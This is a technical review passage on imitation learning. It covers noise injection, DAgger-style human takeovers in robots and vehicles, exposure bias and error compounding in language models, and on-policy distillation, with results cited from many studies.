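The two-system example shows why this works. If noise moves a to 0.01 while b is zero, the expert in system 1 responds with u = −0.014 and the expert in system 2 with u = 0.009, which gives the learner the missing information about how to react to a. More generally, the learner's errors enter the system through its actions, as the noise does, so both push the state in the same directions. The noise moves the state most in the directions where errors grow fastest.

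The undisturbed runs matter because an expert under constant disturbance may hardly ever be exactly on its usual path. A learner trained only on disturbed runs could fit them perfectly and still be wrong on the path itself. With both kinds of data, the theorem bounds the learner's total error by a constant times

T/σ² × (its error on the mixed data).

The expert must keep the system stable, but the system does not have to be open-loop stable. The system, the expert and the learner must all be smooth, and σ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are.

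### Comparisons with DAgger

Zhang and colleagues compared noise injection with DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, using runs of 300 decisions. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. DAgger and DART divided the same number of runs into five rounds of collection and retraining. The expert made half of the decisions in DAgger's runs.

On HalfCheetah, strong enough noise did much better than plain cloning and about as well as the two methods that use several rounds. The strongest noise changed each of the six controls by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Recording the disturbed actions as labels, instead of the intended ones, ruined performance. The share of undisturbed runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

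On Humanoid, noise injection reliably improved performance, while DAgger and DART could do worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's difficulty to poor runs by the learner. A Humanoid run ends when the figure falls, so a weak early policy also collects fewer states per run. They think DART had difficulty because it concentrated the noise too strongly in particular directions.

This seems to contradict the DART experiments, where DAgger did well on Humanoid and untuned noise in all directions did badly. The size of the noise is a likely reason. The untuned noise had a variance of 1 on each of Humanoid's 17 controls, so a typical disturbance had a length of about √17, or 4.1. The noise in the later study had a length of at most 0.25. If the two studies used the same action scale, the untuned noise was typically at least 16 times as large. The DART experiments also kept only 50 decisions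 from each demonstration, which makes the results harder to compare.

### Whether repeated queries are unnecessary

Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation does not require repeated, adaptive interaction with the expert. Their theorem supports this for tasks that meet its conditions. The expert still has to show recoveries, but no one has to return to the expert after each round of training to ask about the learner's latest mistakes.

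The theorem gives a useful guarantee only if the learner can reach a low error on the mixed data. A learner that lacks the capacity or information to match its expert may not, and DAgger has its clearest theoretical advantage in those cases. Smoothness is also a strong assumption for robots, because their motion can change abruptly when a foot or gripper makes contact.

Noise also covers only states near the expert's path. If a racing driver's steering is slightly disturbed, the learner sees how to return to the middle of the paved road, but not what to do after taking the muddy track. DAgger would collect labels wherever the learner ended up, even after a large mistake like that. Larger disturbances would cover more states, but they can be dangerous on a real machine, and Zhang and colleagues note that even moderate noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

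The experimental evidence against repeated queries comes from two simulated bodies with neural networks as experts, which respond consistently no matter how often they are disturbed. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated interaction would add to noise injection. An engineer who can safely disturb the expert has good reason to try noise injection first, since it takes only one round of data collection. If the trained policy still fails far from the demonstrated path, the engineer then has good reason to ask for labels on the learner's own states.

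## Human corrections in robots and vehicles

A person who labels states for DAgger, like the drone pilot, has to steer without feedback from the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people need this feedback to control a machine well.

Sharing control creates other problems. If DAgger's β is between 0 and 1, each decision is randomly assigned to the person or the learner, and the steering seems to respond late. Pilots who sense that they have lost some control tend to overcorrect. Switching can make a car unstable even if the person and the learner would each drive it steadily alone. A larger β gives the person more control, but at β = 1 the method is behavior cloning.

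### Taking over instead of labeling

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until a person judges that the car is in an unsafe state. The person then takes over, steers the car back to safety without interruption, and returns control. In the test car, the person took over by turning the wheel and returned control by pressing a button.

Only the person's actions during takeovers go into the dataset. At each takeover, the program also records the learner's "doubt", which is how much the outputs of its several networks differ. The average doubt over the last quarter of takeovers serves as a warning threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided 12 times as often per meter when it started in states above the threshold as when it started in states below it.

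Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road with stationary cars to avoid. All began with the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily in simulation. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, as the expert's share of decisions fell from 85% to 44%. The researchers suspect that the apparent lag had spoiled the labels. In a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once in about a kilometer. DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's stayed on the road without a collision. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving for a statistical conclusion.

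### Who decides when to take over

Human gating requires someone to watch the learner all the time. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) had already proposed an automatic alternative, SafeDAgger. A second network predicts whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the expert drives, and SafeDAgger adds only those states to the dataset. In a racing simulator, a cloned policy with this safeguard completed its test laps while the expert drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. The expert was a program, though, which can take over instantly and doesn't get tired.

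Disagreement can be a poor measure of danger. For example, a robot's gripper can take many paths through empty space, but a tiny difference matters when it closes on an object. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore requests a takeover when the state is unfamiliar or when the learner's estimated chance of finishing the task is low. The engineer sets how often to request takeovers, such as on 1% of steps, and the program chooses the thresholds to match.

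They tested the rules on a simulated robot that must pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The table gives averages for successful training runs, and then the final policy's success rate without help.

| Method | What starts a takeover | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person's judgment | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
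| ThriftyDAgger | Unfamiliar state or low chance of success | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

Plain cloning succeeded 24% of the time with a similar amount of human data. ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger may be partly due to its longer takeovers, which supplied about twice as many human actions per run.

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

C × (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers, I is the number of actions in each, and L is the time lost in switching control back and forth, measured in steps. With the averages in the table, HG-DAgger costs 1.49L + 20.3 steps per run and ThriftyDAgger costs 0.88L + 43.6. ThriftyDAgger is therefore cheaper only if switching takes more than about 38 steps. But the formula leaves out the time that HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching. DAgger's fixed schedule is the most demanding, since the person has to supply an action at every step,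 or 1,500 in the one-minute drive.

The drawback of constant watching was clearer when ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory game between the robots' requests for help. On average, they found 33 pairs of cards while the robots completed 9.2 tasks. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and had no time for the game, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks.

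Newer robot systems have often kept the human takeover. They change what the person does during it, or what training does with the recording.

### Going back before trying again

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds that operators of robot arms usually push the task forward when they take over. If the robot is about to miss a shirt's collar with a hanger, for example, the operator finishes inserting the hanger. The learner then has to master a difficult movement from an unfamiliar position. In RaC, the operator instead moves the robot back to a familiar position first and then completes the current part of the task.

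Going back is usually easier to learn than inserting the hanger, which has to enter the collar precisely, because the robot can try again from many positions. It also allows repeated attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time, three attempts raise the chance of success to 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. Going back departs from ordinary imitation because it undoes progress, and an ideal expert would rarely do it. In a 1% sample of DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, only 3.7% of the runs contained such a recovery.

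RaC also ends the run after each takeover. If the robot continued, it would reach the later parts of the task from states the person helped create. The dataset keeps the person's actions and any runs the robot completed without help. In simulation, ending runs early improved learning even when operators did not have to go back first.

On a shirt-hanging task with two arms, RaC succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials after five hours of data collection. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and setups differed, so the comparison is rough. In the researchers' own shirt-hanging tests, RaC matched the performance of training on ordinary demonstrations with at most half as much data, and it also outperformed HG-DAgger.

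Later RaC policies succeeded more often, and their successful runs contained more recoveries. This fits the explanation that retrying helps, although those policies had also trained on more data.

### Adding the robot's own attempts

Takeovers are good for fixing large mistakes, but Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note in *π∗0.6* that takeovers also interrupt the robot, vary in quality, and do little to improve subtle aspects of its behavior, such as speed. The researchers work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, whose model π∗0.6 is a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They train it with RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts.

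A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and gives states that lead to failure a very low value. RECAP uses these predictions to score each action by what happens over the next 50 steps, or one second. If the predicted time remaining falls from 1,000 steps to 900, the robot is 50 steps ahead of expectation, and if it stays at 1,000, the robot is 50 steps behind.

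Training adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the input for actions whose gain exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. With the usual threshold, about 40% of the robot's own data gets the positive label. The policy learns from both kinds of data, and engineers then run it with the positive label. Human corrections always get the positive label, which assumes that the person's actions were good.

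The methods therefore make different use of the same takeover:

| Method | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | No labels | Return to safety | No labels until the next takeover |
| RaC | No labels | Return to a familiar state, then correction | Run ends |
| RECAP | Robot's actions, marked positive or negative | Correction, always marked positive | Robot's actions, marked positive or negative |

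For making espresso, Amin and colleagues collected 414 unaided attempts and 429 with corrections in a single round. For folding varied laundry, they collected 450 unaided attempts and 287 with corrections. In both cases, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as it had after training on demonstrations, and about half as many attempts failed. It succeeded at least 90% of the time on espresso, and in one run it made drinks for 13 hours straight.

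These results don't show how much the corrections contributed, because no baseline used one kind of new data without the other. On an easier laundry task, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts, with no corrections, raised the number of tasks completed per hour by 50%. That policy already succeeded most of the time, so it had less need for someone to show it how to recover from mistakes.

In another test, the robot learned to stop folding a shirt with its collar facing down, and the final policy succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this came entirely from reinforcement learning, without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test. The result is therefore weak evidence that corrections are unnecessary.

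### Making more recoveries from each takeover

A recorded takeover shows only one way to recover. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) creates more examples around it by displacing the robot slightly from the recorded path and calculating a smooth movement back. Pomerleau had used shifted images in a similar way, and DART had already matched disturbances to a learner's errors, but this method does not require anyone to control a machine while noise disturbs it.

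The size of the displacements is based on a diffusion policy's own errors. The program adds noise to an expert action and has the policy remove it. With more noise, the result depends less on the expert and more on the policy. The program runs these blended actions in simulation at 13 noise levels, measures how far the robot settles from the recorded path, and estimates how far the policy would drift on its own. Comparing the policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones shows which directions the errors tend to take.

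In a simulated task where a three-part arm reaches around obstacles, cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. Five rounds of HG-DAgger raised this to 87.3%, and adding the extra recoveries raised it to 89.3%. Averaged over the rounds, the extra recoveries improved on HG-DAgger by 2.8 percentage points. The best fixed displacement size did about as well, but engineers would have had to find it by trial and error, and the best size shrank as the policy improved.

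The benefit was larger in a photorealistic simulation of a robot reaching for an engine lever. HG-DAgger stayed at 58%, the same as cloning, while the new method reached 69% after one round and fell to 63% after two. The standard errors were four to five points, so the drop may be due to chance. Both experiments used an automatic planner as the expert, so they don't show how well the method works with human takeovers, which are less consistent.

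### Vehicles that practice in simulation

For cars, simulation can replace most of the takeovers. comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot, trains its driving policy on states that the policy reaches in simulation. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators based on recordings of human driving. One estimates the distance to everything in a camera image and redraws the scene from a new position. The other uses a *world model*, a network that generates the next image from earlier images and the car's movement.

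The redrawn images are reliable only within about four meters of the recorded position. Their flaws vary with how far the car has moved, and the policy learns to steer by those flaws, much as ALVINN did with its smeared lane lines. The redrawn images also can't show another driver reacting when the car swerves. The world model can generate new scenes, but not with perfect accuracy. When the researchers moved the simulated car half a meter sideways, the generated images showed a somewhat smaller shift.

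A model, rather than a person, labels the simulated mistakes. It receives images and positions from a few seconds later in the human recording and predicts a path from the car's current position to that later point. Goff and colleagues call this pull toward the human's path "recovery pressure". Without the later images and positions, the model's predicted paths don't lead the car back. comma.ai has used policies trained this way in its product.

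*Lao Siji* (2026) applies DAgger's loop to the model that ships with openpilot. Each of five rounds runs the latest policy in scenes reconstructed from real drives, adds the new states to all the earlier ones, and retrains from the shipped model. For some states, a program calculates a path back toward the center of the route. These paths also restore the car's speed, because the shipped model's plans tended to slow to a stop in simulation. For other states, training only penalizes plans that pass too close to obstacles.

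Such training is still not the norm. *CRAFT* (2026) describes driving policies as trained largely by imitation near expert states, and *RoG-DAgger* (2026) finds that most end-to-end driving models learn mainly from fixed recordings. Reinforcement learning in simulation is an alternative, but *OPTED* (2026) explains that it needs many steps, and generating camera images for each step takes a lot of computation. *OPTED* needs fewer images because a teacher that works without them labels the states the policy reaches.

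Methods also differ in how far they let the car drift from the human's path. According to *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), the related methods CAT-K and RoaD keep simulated runs close to that path. The paper's own method, which predicts how vehicles will move, lets the runs drift freely and still uses the human's recorded future path as the target. This avoids manual labels, but that path may no longer be a sensible target once the car is far from it or other drivers would have reacted differently.

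### Late takeovers, inconsistent operators and missing crashes

A takeover usually starts after the mistake that made it necessary. If a driver needs one second to notice and react, a policy that steers 25 times a second makes 25 more decisions before the driver takes over. HG-DAgger records how the driver returns to safety but gives no correct action for the decisions that led to the takeover. RECAP can mark those decisions as negative, although this doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. An automatic rule could act sooner. Zhang and Cho trained one version of SafeDAgger to predict disagreement a second ahead, and it learned about as well in simulation.

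People also give inconsistent corrections. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that a person acts partly from memory and may respond differently when the same state occurs again. Instructions can reduce this variation. In RaC's simulated task, operators who had to begin each takeover with a recovery spent roughly as long going back as pushing the task forward. Without that rule, operators spent three to ten times as long pushing forward as going back.

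Safety limits the data further. Kelly and colleagues consider HG-DAgger unsuitable where a person can't recognize danger and react quickly. Even with a quick supervisor, the dataset contains few of the most dangerous states, as with the drone. Simulated crashes are safe but may not provide useful training data. *Lao Siji* discards everything after the first infraction in a run. In Wang and Kantor's engine task, most failures were collisions within the first second, which left the expert little time to demonstrate a recovery.

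## Do errors accumulate when language models read their own output?

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Its basic training is behavior cloning on text that people wrote, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. When the model writes by itself, every token it picks becomes part of its next input, which may come to look unlike human text. This mismatch is covariate shift, and *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls it *exposure bias* because training exposes the model to human text but never to its own predictions.

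### Early remedies

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed mixing the model's own tokens into its training input. At each position, the training program randomly gives the model either the true previous token or one the model picked itself. The program nearly always gives the true token early in training, then increases the share of the model's own tokens.

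In a photo-captioning test, scheduled sampling raised the score for word overlap with human captions (BLEU-4) from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing tokens with random words instead raised it to 29.2, so about a fifth of the gain came from noise of any kind. A model trained only on its own tokens scored 11.2.

Scheduled sampling resembles DAgger but has no expert to label the states the model reaches. It takes each label from the same position in the reference text, whatever the model has written. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of the reference "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the label for its next word is "walk" again. In 2015 there was generally no practical way to compute the best next word after an arbitrary mistake. A stronger language model can now supply a training signal for such cases, which is the basis of on-policy distillation.

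*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) showed that scheduled sampling's objective is also inconsistent, which means a model can learn the wrong distribution of text even from unlimited data. Suppose half the training texts are "black cat" and half are "white dog". If the model always receives its own first word as input, the label for the second word is "cat" half the time regardless of that first word. The model therefore learns to write "black dog" as often as "black cat".

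Scheduled sampling also slows training. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, normally train on all positions of a text at once. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the original method must instead process each text in order, because the model has to pick one token before the next input exists.

Ranzato and colleagues dropped the position-by-position labels. Their method, MIXER, lets the model finish a sentence by itself and then rewards it for overlap with the reference. Reinforcement learning from a random start never worked in their tests, because choosing randomly among roughly 10,000 words almost never produces a good sentence. MIXER therefore starts from an ordinarily trained model and at first applies the reward to only the last two or three words, then extends the rewarded part backward in stages to cover the whole sentence.

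| Task and score | Next-word training | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (ROUGE-2) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation (BLEU-4) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Captioning (BLEU-4) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

MIXER changed both the text the model trained on and the score it was trained to maximize, so the table doesn't show how much exposure bias had lowered the model's scores. Neither method became the standard way to train language models. MIXER needed a carefully tuned schedule, and its reward measured only word overlap.

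Some researchers also doubted whether the problem was large enough to need a remedy. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested this on models with ordinary next-token training. It reports that the mismatch reduced quality, but that the loss was limited and did not grow as the preceding text got longer. The models tended to return to normal text after a distorted beginning. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) adds that researchers had never separated exposure bias from ordinary prediction error. They took small improvements in test likelihood as a sign of less exposure bias, although any better model would show those too.

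### LeCun's calculation

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a more pessimistic argument in 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (*autoregressive* means that each output becomes part of the next input). Suppose every token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The formula on his slide, which PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes, gives the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct:

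P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

| Error rate e | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With the error rate fixed at e, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially because a single wrong token counts as complete failure. This decay doesn't involve covariate shift, which would cause more errors by raising e after a mistake.

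*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to reach a more optimistic conclusion. A model with accuracy p per step can take ln(s)/ln(p) steps and still succeed with probability s. For a 50% chance of success, an accuracy of 99% allows 69 steps and 99.9% allows 693. An improvement that looks small on a short test can therefore make the longest tasks a model can complete ten times longer.

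Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that nothing can repair them. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. At the same error rate, fewer answers contain an error when errors cluster. If one in ten 1,000-token answers contains ten wrong tokens and the rest contain none, the error rate per token is still 0.001, but 90% of the answers are correct, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

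The error rate e also differs greatly between models. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that had to answer directly managed about six at most. Among models that reasoned first, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about 0.0001 per addition.

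Repeating steps can lower e further. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes executing MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short code, through 196 interdependent tool calls. At 99% accuracy per call, with independent errors, the chance of getting all 196 right would be 14%. The system made the basic steps reliable by comparing several attempts at each. If each step uses the majority result of three independent attempts, each 99% accurate, the error rate per step falls to 0.03%, and the chance of 196 correct steps rises to 94%.

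### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar calculation to whole tasks. METR, a research organization, had run AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each would take a person. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time described the results about as well as METR's own curve. An agent then has a half-life h, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

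S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, for example from 50% to 25%. The formula also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half of the time at 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% length is 19 minutes. METR had measured 15. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success fell more slowly. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would predict 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%.

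In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A more general formula,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

lets the failure rate fall during a task (k below 1) or rise (k above 1), with s setting the time scale. Fitted to METR's data, k was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, which suggested that agents became less likely to fail as they went on.

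Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success rate against task length can't show how the failure rate changes within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks of each length and ten hours on the other half. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks, 56% of two-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, an agent that completed 72% of one-hour tasks would complete only 51% of two-hour tasks and 4% of ten-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall with time, even though it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

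Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two independent one-hour runs both succeed equals the chance that one two-hour run succeeds, which is 56% in the example. If the failure rate rises during a task, a single run must be shorter than two hours to have the same chance of success as the two one-hour runs together.

In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. The rate appeared to rise for all five frontier models in one data release. In a later release, the result depended on the source of the human times, and none of the ten frontier models showed a clear rise on tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. A rising rate could mean that errors compound, or that longer tasks are harder for agents per minute of human time. Zhao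 concludes that experiments need to observe the same task at several lengths.

### Models that err more after their own errors

Sinha and colleagues had already built such a task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model did not have to plan or use outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, stayed completely correct through turn 15 in fewer than half of the runs.

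To measure whether the error rate itself changed, the researchers scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure also fell over the run. The drop could have occurred because longer inputs are harder to process, so the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain different shares of errors and compared accuracy at turn 100.

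Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but also made more mistakes when it contained errors. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

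Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. Alternatively, removing their reasoning from earlier turns may have weakened the influence of the history. Models that didn't reason did better when they were shown only the most recent turns, but that works only when a task doesn't depend on older information.

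Reasoning protects models less when the history contains a complete wrong argument. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem together with a failed solution and told them to check it before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
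|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and on some other problem sets they lost none. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not restore their original accuracy on most tasks. In an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than were solutions written without a draft. A wrong total alone, as in the addition task, may be easier to ignore than a wrong method.

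Most of this evidence comes from drafts that other models wrote, so it measures sensitivity to errors in general. But GPT-OSS-20B also got worse when it repeatedly revised its own answers, while a majority vote among its independent attempts improved with more attempts.

An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records without reasoning and write a running count after each one. The count was right at all 8,000 steps of 20 runs. Serval then changed one answer in each run so that the count was 10 too high. About 20 steps later, the model was still adding one correctly, but the count was still 10 too high in all 20 runs. When every later message included the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

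### Repairing a mistake before the answer ends

LeCun's formula changes if a model can notice and correct its own mistakes. A model that reasons before answering can write a wrong step, reject it and try again, since only the final answer has to be right. Suppose it repairs a share c of its errors. The chance of a correct answer becomes

P(correct) = (1 − e(1 − c))^n.

If each token independently has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, a 10,000-token output has a 0.005% chance of containing no errors. That chance rises to 37% if the model repairs 90% of its errors, and to 90% if it repairs 99%. Checking can also raise the error rate. If the model repairs 90% of its errors but changes one correct token in 1,000 to a wrong one, the rate goes from 0.001 to 0.0011.

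This formula gives each error one chance of repair. A model may instead keep getting chances as it continues to write. Let e be the probability of leaving the right track at each step and r the probability of returning to it from the wrong one. After enough steps, the chance of being on the right track settles at

r/(e + r).

If a language model goes off track with probability e at each token and, once off track, recovers with probability r at each token, the long-run probability that it is on track at a given token is r/(e + r). With e = 0.001 and r = 0.05, this is 98% whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 100,000, so it doesn't decay exponentially with length. If errors in the context make the model less likely to recover, and r falls to 0.001, the probability falls to 50%. The result doesn't apply to mistakes that can't be undone, such as sending a wrong email.

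Measurements of how well models correct their own errors are mixed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that models asked to correct their reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve and can get worse. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model was right 94% of the time and corrected only 16.7%. The strongest model's errors may have been harder to correct.

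Asking models to check their work does not reliably stop errors from accumulating either. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total at every turn. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the extra text filled their context window. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Models learn some of the ability to recover from ordinary next-token training, since that was the only training the models in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* had. Supervised examples can add to this ability. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned models to start over after judging a draft wrong, which recovered part of the lost accuracy.

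Reinforcement learning is a likely source of the rest, because it trains a model on text that includes its own mistakes and rewards it for reaching a correct answer anyway. Ranzato and colleagues had the same idea in 2015, but they used much weaker models and rewarded word overlap. The Qwen3 results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the reasoning models differed from the others in how much of their earlier text they received as well as in their training.

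## On-policy distillation: a teacher grades the student's own text

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one reward for a whole answer. If a 5,000-token solution fails because of one wrong step, the reward doesn't show which step it was. On-policy distillation also trains a student model on text it wrote itself, but a teacher model supplies a signal at every token.

### How the method works

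1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the answer. At each position, it calculates how likely it would have been to write the student's token, given the prompt and everything the student had written so far.
3. Training raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student did, and lowers it for tokens that the teacher finds less likely.
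4. The updated student writes new answers, and the steps repeat.

Step 1 takes most of the time because the student has to write tokens one after another, while the teacher can score all the tokens of a finished text at once. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), an ordinary training step took 868 seconds, and using three scoring models instead of one teacher added only 20% to that time.

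The usual objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Let s_t be the prompt and the text so far, π_S the student and π_T the teacher. At position t the divergence is

KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σ_a π_S(a | s_t) log [π_S(a | s_t) / π_T(a | s_t)],

where the sum covers every token a in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Training minimizes the total over all positions in texts that the student wrote.

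A vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, so storing every probability for a long answer takes a lot of memory. Training for long reasoning therefore often uses only the token a_t that the student picked. The signal for that token is

Δ_t = log π_T(a_t | s_t) − log π_S(a_t | s_t),

and the loss is −Δ_t log π_S(a_t | s_t), with Δ_t treated as a fixed number. Averaged over the student's possible choices, Δ_t equals minus the reverse KL divergence.

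Suppose the problem is "Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?" and the student begins its answer with "12 + 5".

| Student's token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| + | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |

Training penalizes only the plus sign. The 5 is part of a wrong calculation, but the teacher would probably also write 5 after "12 +". A penalty for the wrong final answer would normally apply to all three tokens.

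The student can't learn from the score of −3.00 alone what to write instead of the plus sign. Suppose the student gives the minus sign a probability of 0.30 and the multiplication sign 0.10, while the teacher gives them 0.96 and 0.01. If the student picks the minus sign in another attempt, the score is +1.16, and if it picks the multiplication sign, the score is −2.30. The average score, weighted by how often the student picks each of the three signs, is −1.68, so the divergence at this position is 1.68.

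Like DAgger, on-policy distillation trains the learner on states that the learner reached. DAgger's expert would label the state after "12" with its own action, the minus sign, whatever the student had written, whereas the teacher here scores the student's action. A student that almost never tries the minus sign could therefore take a long time to discover it. DAgger also keeps the data from every round, while on-policy distillation usually trains on fresh text at each update.

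### From DAgger to language models

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) took the idea directly from DAgger and described distillation as imitation learning with an expert that the learner can query. Its method, generalized knowledge distillation, is closer to DAgger than the version above because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A setting λ determines how much of the training text comes from the student, and the rest comes from a fixed dataset. λ resembles DAgger's β, but it applies to whole batches of text, whereas β divides individual decisions between expert and learner.

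"On-Policy Distillation of Language Models" tested the method on summarization, translation and arithmetic, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. The students first had ordinary fine-tuning, since a teacher can't give useful feedback on very poor text. Training on the students' own text then improved them about twice as much as standard distillation did (2.1 times on summarization, 1.7 on translation and 1.9 on arithmetic).

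*MiniLLM* (2023) introduced the reverse KL objective for students that are too small to match their teacher everywhere. Standard distillation minimizes the forward KL divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes a student for leaving out anything the teacher might write. Suppose a teacher gives two good tokens a probability of 0.495 each and a bad one 0.01, and the student is so limited that it can only write the first good token every time or pick uniformly among all three. The forward divergence is infinite for the first option and 0.36 for the second, so minimizing it selects a student that writes the bad token a third of the time. The reverse divergence is 0.70 and 0.91 respectively, so minimizing it selects the student that always writes a good token.

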